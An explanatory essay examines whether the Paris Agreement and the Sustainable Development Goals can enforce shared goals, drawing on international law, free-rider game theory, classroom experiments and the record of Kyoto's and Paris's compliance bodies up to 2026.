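# Can international agreements such as the Paris Agreement and the Sustainable Development Goals enforce shared global goals?

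## What did countries agree to, and what would enforcing it mean?

On 25 September 2015, the United Nations (UN) General Assembly adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) for 2030, on subjects including poverty, hunger, health, schooling and the oceans. On 12 December, governments adopted the Paris Agreement, which set a limit for global warming. The two overlap, since the thirteenth SDG is to act on climate change. The Paris Agreement is a treaty, which is binding under international law, while the SDGs are part of a political declaration, which creates no legal duty. Neither text contains a penalty for governments that fall short.

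### A treaty whose numbers each country chooses

Governments negotiated the *Paris Agreement* under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Article 2 sets the goal of holding the rise in the average global temperature to "well below 2 °C" above pre-industrial levels, while "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5 °C. The agreement has 194 members, or parties, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. It had 195 until the United States left in January 2026.

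Each party to the Paris Agreement writes its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and submits a new one every five years. The treaty does not specify how much any one country must cut, but under its terms each new plan "will" go further than the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition".

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, an earlier climate treaty, set binding emissions targets for 37 individual states and the European Union, as the International Court of Justice notes in its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). They had to bring emissions an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012, and a state that missed its target could be in breach of international law. Under the Paris Agreement, each party sets its own target and decides how demanding to make it.

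An agreement can be binding without all of its clauses being equally binding. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, distinguishes the form of an agreement from the legal character of its clauses. A text either is a treaty or isn't, but the clauses inside a treaty lie on a spectrum. Where each one falls depends on how clear a standard it contains, how strong its verb is, how precise it is and whether anyone checks compliance. Of the 19 paragraphs on cutting emissions in the Paris Agreement, 11 contain the mandatory "shall", but the paragraph on highest possible ambition does not.

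### Goals without legal force

The UN General Assembly set out the Sustainable Development Goals in *Transforming our world* (resolution 70/1), which it adopted without a vote in 2015. The 17 goals have 169 targets, which governments defined as "aspirational and global". Each government sets its own national targets based on its circumstances and answers for them mainly to its parliament and citizens. The UN states on its website that the goals are not legally binding, though it expects governments to draw up national frameworks for reaching them.

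A party to the Paris Agreement may leave, but it has to give formal notice and wait a year. The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 and ceased to be a party on 27 January 2026, according to the UN's official notification, *United States of America* (2025). The Sustainable Development Goals are not legally binding, so a government can reject them without a notice period. On 4 March 2025, the US representative Edward Heartney told the General Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" them, as Besheer reported in *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena* (2025).

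### Duties of conduct and duties of result

International lawyers distinguish between obligations of conduct, which are duties to try, and obligations of result, which are duties to succeed. Mayer (2018), in *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change*, defines an obligation of conduct as a duty to make "an honest endeavour", whatever the outcome. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment. A courier has an obligation of result, because the parcel must arrive. Mayer argues that a government may reasonably hesitate to guarantee a given emissions figure, since nobody can predict what reaching it will cost, and that obligations of conduct are therefore more than a concession to reluctant states.

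Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement contains both kinds of duty. Its first sentence requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain an NDC. This is a duty of result, because a government has either filed its plan or it hasn't. The treaty's compliance committee took up the cases of 171 parties over missing plans in 2025, and 45 had still filed nothing by the time C2ES published *Mobilizing Paris Agreement compliance in the "Era of Implementation"* (2026). The second sentence creates a duty of conduct: the parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures" with the aim of achieving what they have pledged. In the United Nations text of the opinion, the judges explain that a state breaks such a duty if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it uses them all and still misses its target. A country that pledges a 40 per cent cut and achieves 25 per cent has therefore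 not necessarily violated anything, and anyone alleging a breach would have to show that it did not try hard enough.

The judges read the temperature goal as addressed to the parties as a whole, so warming above 1.5 °C would not by itself put any particular state in breach.

The SDG targets often sound much stricter. Some set a plain result, such as target 1.1, which is to "eradicate extreme poverty for all people everywhere" by 2030. Others are closer to describing conduct, such as target 1.3, on putting social protection systems in place. The SDGs contain the firmest promises of results, but they create no legal duties, so the wording makes no legal difference.

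The International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion narrowed the freedom that governments have under Paris. The judges rejected an argument made before the court that each government could decide the content of its NDC entirely for itself. They took 1.5 °C to be the parties' primary temperature goal and held that the NDCs, taken together, must be capable of achieving it. Each party must do its utmost, under a standard that is "stringent" but varies with the country's past emissions and level of development.

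It is unclear how much this changes in practice. *The ICJ's Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States*, a textbook chapter from the CAUL OER Collective, points out that an advisory opinion does not bind states, although this one was unanimous and carries authority. Rajamani, who was counsel for Vanuatu in the proceedings, admires the outcome but finds two of its steps weak. The judges treated "will" in the clause on ambition as if it were "shall", although the negotiators had chosen their verbs carefully. The parties have also never dropped the 2 °C end of their goal, and they reaffirmed the whole range at their conference in Belém in November 2025, months after the opinion. Her larger worry is that the treaty's review bodies have no authority to judge whether a plan is ambitious enough. Because all plans must meet the standard "taken together", it is also unclear which countries must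 do more when the total falls short. The judges listed factors to weigh but gave no formula.

### Compliance, effectiveness and attainment

A state can do everything an agreement requires even if the agreement makes no difference or the shared goal is not reached. Compliance means doing what the rule requires, for whatever reason. Effectiveness is the difference the agreement makes compared with what would have happened without it. Attainment means reaching the shared goal, again for whatever reason.

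In a hypothetical world with only two countries, A and B agree that their joint emissions in 2030 should be no more than 110 million tonnes. Each then chooses its own pledge, so the two pledges may add up to more than the agreed limit.

| Million tonnes in 2030 | Without the agreement | Pledged | Emitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Country B | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Together | 180 | 140 | 160 |

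Suppose Country A keeps its promise exactly, but had promised only what it expected to emit anyway. It complies fully, and the agreement has no effect on its emissions. Country B misses its own target by 20 million tonnes, and a newspaper would report it as the country that failed. Yet B is the only country whose emissions the agreement changed, and it emits 20 million tonnes less than it would have without the agreement. The shared goal is still missed by 50 million tonnes.

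Those 50 million tonnes have two sources. The pledges add up to 140 million tonnes when the goal is 110 million, which leaves an ambition gap of 30 million between what countries have pledged and what the goal requires. The other 20 million are the implementation gap, the difference between what countries have pledged and what their policies deliver. For real countries, analysts have to estimate this second gap by projecting 2030 emissions from policies now in force. Enforcing B's pledge would close the implementation gap, but the countries would still miss the goal by 30 million tonnes because the pledges they chose fall short of it.

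Governments knew about the first of these gaps before they adopted the Paris Agreement. Eleven weeks earlier, in the UN General Assembly resolution that created the SDGs, they noted "with grave concern" a significant gap between existing climate pledges and a path to limiting warming to 2 °C or 1.5 °C. In March 2023, the General Assembly recorded the same concern about the pledges made under the agreement when it asked the International Court of Justice for its opinion.

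### Enforcement without a world government

The world has no police force, and no court has automatic authority over every state. Enforcement between states therefore has to include more than punishment. It covers any arrangement that leaves a state worse off for breaking a commitment than for keeping it. Several such arrangements exist, and they suit some commitments much better than others.

Reciprocity is the oldest means of enforcement. Each side keeps its word because the other will stop keeping its own if it doesn't, which is roughly why governments protect one another's diplomats. Reciprocity works badly for the Paris Agreement and the Sustainable Development Goals. A country that burned more coal because a neighbour broke its climate pledge would damage its own climate too, and no government would neglect its own poor to punish another for neglecting theirs. Retaliating in another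 field, such as with tariffs, avoids that problem, but it usually hurts both the target and the state that retaliates, and some state has to volunteer to do it.

Reputation is easier for other states to use. They may be slower to make deals with a government that breaks its word, whether it gave that word in a treaty or a political declaration. The damage depends on whether anyone notices and cares. A group of states can also withhold things its members value, such as votes, loans or access to a market. The Paris Agreement has little to withhold, at least from a rich country, because its chief benefit is a more stable climate, which non-members also enjoy, and its finance flows from richer members to poorer ones.

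The International Court of Justice held that a state that breaks climate law must stop, guarantee that the breach won't recur, and make reparation. It also held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole. A lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*, explains that a state that has suffered no damage may therefore demand that a breach stop, though it cannot claim reparation for itself. But the Court can give a binding judgment against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction, in advance or for the case at hand. A state seeking compensation must also prove a sufficiently direct link between one country's wrongful emissions and a particular harm.

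Domestic courts do not need that consent, and governments in many countries are used to obeying them. In January 2026 the Hague District Court ruled in a case over the Caribbean island of Bonaire that the Netherlands had acted unlawfully, because its climate policy was not an equitable contribution to keeping warming to 1.5 °C. Rajamani notes that the judges cited the international opinion, which gave a text that binds no state some force in a national court. In August 2025 a Brazilian court relied on the same opinion to require the authorities to consider climate effects when licensing coal-fired power plants, but the order failed on appeal, and a decision on the merits is still to come. Voters can also enforce an international promise by removing a government that breaks it, though they can just as easily elect one that has promised to break it.

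Something close to that happened in the United States, which is the second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases and the largest in history, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. It rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021 under President Biden and pledged to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent, then left under President Trump. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) records that it has since given notice that it will also leave the parent convention, effective 27 February 2027. Both treaties allow members to leave, so none of this broke them. The International Court of Justice considers that a country outside the treaties still has duties under customary law (the unwritten rules that bind all states) and must be able to show that its policies meet them, but it is hard to see who would make the United States do so.

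The test of whether an agreement can "reliably enforce" a shared goal is whether it would hold a large, unwilling state to a demanding promise. Almost any agreement will look well enforced if one counts only states that wanted to act anyway, promises that require little, or small countries that cannot risk annoying their neighbours.

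## Why is it hard to make states keep a costly promise?

A government can accept that every country would gain if all of them cut their emissions, and still gain more by leaving the cuts to others. Economists call this free riding, which means benefiting from others' efforts without sharing the cost. It can happen without bad faith whenever one country bears the cost of an effort that benefits all of them.

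### Ten countries and a shared benefit

Suppose ten identical countries can each choose whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it $5 billion a year and is worth $2 billion a year to every country, including the one that makes it.

A country that cuts alone pays 5 and gets 2 back, so it loses 3. If all ten cut, each pays 5 and gets 20 back, a gain of 15. But whatever the others do, each country is 3 better off not cutting, because it saves 5 and gives up only the 2 its own cut would have brought it. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated.

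| Countries that cut | Gain to each that cuts | Gain to each that doesn't | Total gain for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 15 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 45 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 60 |
| 9 | 13 | 18 | 135 |
| 10 | 15 | – | 150 |

Now suppose the countries can form an agreement that they are free to join or leave. The members decide together, and they cut only if that leaves them better off than if none of them did. Two members would lose 1 each by cutting, so an agreement between two countries produces no cuts. With three members, each gains 1 by cutting, and the seven outsiders gain 6 each without cutting.

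The group of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop cutting, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 1. But no country wants to be the fourth member, because it would get 3 by joining and 6 by staying out. Larger groups lose members for the same reason until only three are left. The ten countries then gain a total of 45, when they could have gained 150.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) applied this kind of reasoning to treaties. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, so it holds without a higher authority. The ten-country example is a simplified version of one of his two models. In the example, countries are identical, care only about their own gains, know one another's costs and benefits, and cannot pay each other to join. Barrett's model also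 leaves the terms of the agreement open, so the number of members, their promises and the outsiders' actions all depend on one another.

Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource. Likewise, if the example had a hundred countries instead of ten, the stable group would still have only three members, and it would capture 3 per cent of the possible gain instead of 30.

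Real countries are not identical, which can help. A country so large that its own cut was worth 6 to it would make that cut without any agreement. Payments can also help. A fourth country's cut is worth 6 to the three members together, so they could pay it the 3 it would lose by joining, if they could trust one another not to drop out afterwards. Barrett (1999) finds at least some element of the prisoners' dilemma in problems as different as tuna fishing and pollution of the Black Sea.

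Early climate targets failed, as the example would suggest. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Emissions had instead risen by 32 per cent by 2004, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg adopted the Toronto figure as a national target, and all four missed it. Barrett attributes this to free riding, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since governments also misjudge how fast their economies will grow and lose elections to opponents with other plans.

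### Penalties, and who pays for them

Suppose next that outsiders suffer a penalty, perhaps a tariff on their exports. Without the penalty, a country that leaves the full agreement gets 18 instead of 15, so any penalty above 3 makes leaving worse than staying. With a penalty of 4, a country that left would get 14, so all ten stay in. Proposals for climate clubs, whose members would charge tariffs on goods from non-members, rely on this reasoning. But each country will join in the first place only if it expects enough others to join, because one or two members could impose little penalty on the rest.

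Somebody also has to bear the cost of charging the tariff. If there are nine members, bringing in a tenth is worth 2 to each of them, so together they would gain by spending anything less than 18. But a member that had to bear a cost of 3 alone would refuse, because it would gain only 2, and each of the nine would prefer that another member did it. Countries can therefore free ride on punishment as well as on emissions cuts.

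If the tenth country still holds out, the nine have to impose a penalty that hurts them too, even though the threat of it has already failed. Barrett argues that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. He adds that harsh trade restrictions to support an agreement that others think unfair might only start a trade war. Stronger penalties can also lead governments to promise less to avoid them. In his view, a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require large cuts, but pushing harder on any one of these tends to weaken the others.

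The Kyoto Protocol shows how a formal penalty can fail to deter countries from breaking a promise. Under rules that negotiators agreed in 2001, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much between 2008 and 2012 would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its next target required its consent, so it could hold out for a looser one, or accept the target and miss it again. The only punishment other countries could impose was to suspend it from trading emissions permits. Barrett points out that shutting out a large seller would raise the price of permits, which gave countries that needed to buy them a reason to object.

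### Why repeated dealings help less than they might

Because governments deal with each other year after year, they can punish cheating without any formal penalty. Suppose all ten countries cut every year, and each has said it will stop for good if anyone cheats. A country that cheats gains 3 in the first year and then loses 15 every year after. Only a government that cared very little about the future would cheat. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, this repeated prisoners' dilemma has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. On this view, institutions are useful mainly because they let governments know who has complied, so that reciprocity and reputation can work.

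The threat looks weaker once a country has cheated. The nine other countries can keep cutting and gain 13 a year each, or carry out the threat, which would leave them with no gain and take 18 a year from the cheat. Most of them would rather not punish the cheat, and a country that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett's second model in 1994 addressed this problem by allowing only "renegotiation-proof" agreements, meaning that the members would not agree to call off the punishment when the time came to carry it out. The outlook for problems with many countries was just as poor.

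In principle, a smaller threat would be enough. If two of the nine suspended their cuts, the cheating country would get 14 a year, less than the 15 it got when it cooperated. But the seven countries that kept cutting would also lose 4 each, although they had done nothing wrong.

Trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements because a government can retaliate by limiting market access for only the country that broke the rules. When the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel found that it had broken the rules, and the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. Climate agreements can't be enforced this way because no country can withhold a stable climate from another country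 alone.

### Do states comply because treaties ask so little?

Governments nevertheless seem to keep most of the treaties they sign, which suggests that free riding doesn't decide everything. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states have a general tendency to comply and that deliberate violations are rare. They offer this as a sensible starting assumption that they can't prove, because nobody could calculate an overall rate of compliance. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They reason that officials follow established rules because working out the costs and benefits afresh each time would take too much effort. Governments also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests, and they feel some duty to obey the law.

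Chayes and Chayes trace most apparent breaches to unclear rules, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't compile the figures without technical help. The remedy is clearer rules, assistance and patient questioning. Chayes and Chayes compare treaties to speed limits, which work tolerably well even though the average American driver exceeds them by perhaps ten miles an hour. They also think that scholars have overestimated free riding, because countries that gain enough from a shared benefit will keep contributing to it even when others don't, as the group of three in the example does.

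Their favourite example of persuasion is a Soviet radar station at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, but this one stood about 700 kilometres inside the border. The Soviet government maintained for years that the station tracked objects in space. Under repeated questioning, it ran out of excuses, admitted the breach and agreed to remove the station. In another case, Japan accepted a ban on the ivory trade in 1989, although the rules allowed it to opt out. But both cases also involved pressure from the United States, which had tied further progress on arms control to the radar and hinted at trade sanctions over ivory.

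In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high, but argue that this may only mean governments have chosen treaties that require nothing difficult. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 per cent, goes to some concerts, and finds that the orchestras make no more mistakes than those in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless because she hasn't noticed that her orchestras now play easier pieces.

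Suppose instead that, in the ten-country example, a cut costs 1 and is worth 2 to the country making it. Each country then gains 1 from its own cut, whatever the others do, so all ten will cut without being asked. A treaty requiring these cuts would have full membership and perfect compliance without penalties, but it would not change what any country does.

Downs and his colleagues measure the "depth" of a treaty by how much it requires states to change what they would otherwise have done. They model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent and can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. An agreement to lower tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than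 about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern does not seem to.

Some states deliberately break their agreements. The great powers' naval treaty, negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s, was unusually ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than announced. Both countries were capable of complying, and the tonnage rules were easy to understand. In fisheries, the governments that most often broke international catch rules were rich enough to monitor their fleets, but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others overfished.

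Both sides cite the campaign against oil pollution from tankers as evidence. For more than two decades, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, with little success, because nobody could watch the captains. In 1978 they began to require new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and his colleagues add that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost its operator about $20,000. It is hard to see how either easy inspection or the threat of detention would have worked as well alone.

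Downs and his colleagues concede that some cases don't fit their argument. Treaties at the end of the Cold War required large cuts in missiles and conventional forces without providing for enforcement, although they suspect that the Soviet Union's collapse caused much of the reduction. They also think that new ideas and changing prices have done more for free trade than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

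The two camps are partly answering different questions, one about compliance and the other about effectiveness. Chayes and Chayes themselves mention that members of the whaling convention fully respected their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Their remedies are much more useful for governments that want to keep a promise but can't than for those that can but would rather not, and the Washington treaty suggests that demanding agreements attract more governments of the second kind. A few well-chosen cases can't establish how common each problem is, so other researchers have compared many treaties statistically.

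### Testing the theory on students

Experimenters can change one feature of an agreement and keep everything else the same, which historians can't do. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips (10 cents each) and ten expensive ones (€1 each). Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15 in a "catastrophe". The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how much to contribute.

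A known threshold makes free riding self-defeating. If all the students are giving 15 chips, which costs each of them €6, a student who gives nothing instead saves €6 but brings on a loss of €15. Barrett observes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, the theoretical paper behind the experiment, that nature in effect enforces such an agreement. The students still have to trust one another, because they waste their money if the group falls short, but each has a good reason to keep the promise if the others do.

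In other groups, a computerised wheel picked a threshold between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had contributed. Once a group has given 100 chips, each further chip lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each student on top of the usual 5. The students therefore face the prisoners' dilemma again, because an expensive chip costs its giver €1 and returns 20 cents, while the ten students together receive €2.

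When the threshold was known, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe, and knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference. When the threshold was unknown, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that catastrophe was certain, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80 per cent. The groups that did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average against 150, but contributed only about half as much as the groups that did. Most of their members gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent of those who knew the threshold gave at least what they had pledged.

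Scientists cannot say exactly how much warming would set off a catastrophe, so the real climate resembles the version in which the students failed. But Barrett and Dannenberg predicted in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that groups would succeed when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and fail when it was wide, and a further experiment strongly supported this prediction. A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that groups cooperate more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold.

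The Paris Agreement relies on pledge and review, in which governments examine one another's progress towards the targets they have chosen. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this idea on 39 groups of five students. They used a similar game, in which the risk of catastrophe fell from certainty to zero as contributions rose from 50 chips to 100. Some groups had no review. In the rest, the students graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, halfway through the contributions or at the end.

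Review led students to set higher targets and pledge more, but it did not significantly raise contributions in any version. The largest difference came when students knew that the others would grade them at the end. They gave 19 per cent more than students without review, and the average risk of catastrophe fell from 84 to 62 per cent. An effect that size would be worthwhile, but with ten groups in each of those two versions, the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect from the other kinds of review. Groups did badly when even one or two members gave very little early on, because the others then cut back too. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend keeping it and adding other measures.

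Students are an imperfect substitute for governments. They played for a few euros, anonymously and on equal terms, and had no voters or coal companies to answer to. Each could see exactly what the others had given, whereas countries state their climate pledges in different units and disagree about what counts as a fair effort. Each game had five or ten players, compared with nearly 200 countries, and free riding generally becomes more tempting in larger groups. These differences suggest that governments would find cooperation harder. But governments negotiate for years, expect to meet again, and can offer each other favours in other fields, none of which the students could do. The students also gave more than theory predicts, since purely self-interested players would have given nothing when the threshold was unknown. The comparisons between versions of a game are more likely to carry over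 to governments than the failure rates, which depend heavily on the sums of money and the rules that the experimenters chose.

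## How does the Paris Agreement try to hold countries to their pledges?

The Paris Agreement has no penalties partly because governments had already tried them in the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto's compliance committee had one branch to help governments in difficulty and another to enforce the rules. A country that exceeded its limit faced a 30 per cent surcharge on its excess emissions, was suspended from permit trading and had to write a plan for making up the difference.

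### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

The enforcement branch had some success in getting countries to fix their emissions accounting. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from permit trading because its system for counting emissions was unreliable. Greece fixed the system and regained its trading rights in November. Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania also lost trading rights for a time over problems with their emissions accounts.

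Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17 per cent above it. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of buying enough permits to comply at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011, the day after a climate conference in Durban ended, he announced that Canada would leave the protocol, which any party could do on a year's notice. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before Canada's target period ended. Canada was no longer a party when reviewers settled the final accounts, and it paid nothing.

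The penalty might not have bound Canada even if it had stayed. Article 18 of the Kyoto Protocol required an amendment to make any penalty binding, and the parties never adopted one. The extra cuts would also have been added to a target for 2013 to 2020 that Canada did not intend to accept. Japan and Russia refused new targets too. The amendment containing the 2013 to 2020 targets did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

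The countries that remained all met their limits for 2008 to 2012, some by buying permits, so the enforcement branch never had to apply the 30 per cent penalty. Much of this compliance was easy because heavy industry had collapsed in the former communist countries in the 1990s, leaving them far below their limits and with surplus permits. The UNFCCC's *A pivotal year for the Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement compliance mechanisms* (2025) records that Kyoto's compliance system has concluded its work.

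Kyoto also left out most of the world's emissions. The United States never ratified it, and China and other developing countries had no targets. By the Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments wanted an agreement that covered everyone, but neither the United States nor China would accept a limit negotiated by others. Copenhagen produced a list of voluntary pledges instead, and the Paris Agreement turned that approach into a treaty. The American negotiators also preferred voluntary pledges because a treaty with binding emissions targets would have needed the support of two-thirds of the Senate, which they had no hope of getting. On the last day in Paris, they noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The French hosts changed the word to "should" before the conference adopted the agreement without a vote.

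### The five-year cycle

The cycle starts with the NDCs, the plans that countries file every five years under Article 4. It is unclear what would count as failing to go beyond the last plan. The treaty's compliance committee could not agree on what makes a plan "successive", according to the UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Some members thought a new plan must run to a later year than the current one. Others thought it could improve on the current plan in some other way, and others that it might simply be the plan a country files every five years in light of the latest global review.

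Article 13 deals with reporting. Every two years, each party must report its emissions and its progress towards its NDC, and rich countries also report the money they have given to poorer ones. The least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. A team of experts checks each report, and the government then answers questions from other governments. Detailed rules that the parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018 forbid the experts from judging whether a country's target or policies are adequate.

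These reviews are running late. By July 2026, experts had carried out 84 of them and 49 parties had taken part in the question sessions, according to the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) of the committee. Another 37 parties were due to take part in November, which would leave 108 yet to take part when the next round of reports fell due on 31 December. The committee asked for enough funding to keep the reviews going.

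The third part of the cycle is the global stocktake under Article 14, which reviews the parties' collective progress every five years. The first ended in Dubai in December 2023. It found the world well off course for the temperature goal, and governments agreed there to move away from fossil fuels. The next is due in 2028. Each new NDC has to be "informed by" the latest stocktake, but the committee has spelled out only the most basic requirement, that a government file its plan after the stocktake ends.

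The experts who review individual countries are not allowed to judge whether their targets are good enough. The stocktake can show that countries' combined efforts fall short, but it does not identify which countries should do more. These limits were deliberate, because many governments would not have joined if foreign officials could grade their plans.

A government must eventually report whether it met its own target. Many current targets are for 2030, and national emissions figures run about two years behind, so the first full accounts of whether those targets were met should come in reports due at the end of 2032. By then, governments will have filed another round of plans, which the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) lists as due on 11 February 2030.

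### What the compliance committee may examine

Article 15 sets up the committee, which has 12 members and must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to file an NDC or a mandatory report, or fails to take part in the question sessions. It can also look into "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a party's reports, but only with that party's consent. In July 2026 the members were still working out what would make an inconsistency significant or persistent.

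The Katowice rules let the committee check whether governments have submitted their plans and reports, but forbid it to consider what those documents contain. A government therefore meets this duty by filing a plan on time, even if the plan promises almost nothing. The committee also cannot open a case because a country missed its emissions target. When it has a case, it can talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend a plan of action or publish a finding of fact. It has no penalty comparable to suspension from emissions trading, which was possible under Kyoto.

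The committee issued its first reprimands in 2023, to two governments. One was the Vatican, which had joined the agreement the year before and had not produced a climate plan (Climate Home News, *Paris agreement's police force begins with rebuke to Vatican*).

The latest round of NDCs gave the committee far more work. Almost every party missed the deadline of 10 February 2025. Ghana Business News' *Only 13 of the 195 Parties to the Paris Agreement communicated their NDC 3.0* (2025) reports that 13 filed on time, although the committee's own figures imply 18. The committee opened cases against the 171 parties that still had no new plan in early April, and against 37 that had not filed all their mandatory reports. Both numbers later fell, according to committee records including the UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026).

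| End of meeting | Parties with a new NDC | Parties without one | Parties missing a mandatory report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 24 of 195 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 32 of 195 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 65 of 195 | 130 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 139 of 194 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 149 of 194 | 45 | 14 |

The reporting figures cover only the 119 parties required to report, so 105 of them had filed everything by July 2026. C2ES states that the committee found 208 parties in breach in 2025, which is more parties than the treaty had. That figure is the number of cases, the sum of 171 missing plans and 37 incomplete sets of reports, so a country that failed both requirements is counted twice.

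C2ES credits the committee with much of the improvement. The committee's letters may well have helped, particularly with governments that had simply fallen behind. But 75 of the plans arrived between October 2025 and March 2026, which included the annual climate conference in Belém, and governments like to have something to announce there. Nobody can tell from the totals how many of the 75 would have arrived anyway.

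Governments told the committee that they had been held back by armed conflict, changes of government, and shortages of staff, money and data, which are similar to the reasons Chayes and Chayes would expect. In Sudan, civil war had stopped the work. These reasons are less convincing as a full explanation for Egypt, Vietnam, Argentina and the Philippines, which are among the world's 40 largest emitters and still had no new plan in July 2026, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *45 länder saknar fortfarande nya klimatplaner* (2026). India had filed its plan only that spring or summer, more than a year late.

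In March 2026 the committee counted 28 governments that had not replied to its letters, and in July there were still 12. Its members disagreed at both meetings about whether to name them and put off the decision, then agreed in September to do so. Their annual report named the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*, which relays reporting by Climate Home News. The committee said it wanted to encourage the three to engage, and invited them to a meeting in early 2027.

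About 30 countries, including Egypt, Vietnam and Argentina, still had no new plan at that point, but they were not named because they had at least replied to a letter or filed a report. Only governments that had ignored the committee completely were named, and North Korea's reputation probably suffered little as a result. Naming is more likely to influence a government that cares what its lenders and trading partners think, but most governments of that kind reply to the committee and so avoid being named.

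Ibrahim, Maljean-Dubois and Owley argue in the *Wake Forest Law Review* that the agreement's success depends on whether countries meet its reporting requirements, because these are its main mandatory elements. But filing a report on time does not itself reduce emissions.

### Leaving on a year's notice

Article 28 allows a party to give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. The US left for the second time in January 2026. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office two months later. Re-entry took 30 days, according to Climate Home News' running record of the treaty's membership, *Which countries have not ratified the Paris climate agreement?* (2018).

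The outgoing Biden administration filed the United States' new NDC on time, which few other countries did. That plan no longer has force under the treaty. In July 2026 the compliance committee complained that the official register still labelled some plans from countries that were not parties as "active", and asked the secretariat to look into it. No other country has left, so the US exit has not set off the general collapse that free-rider theory might predict.

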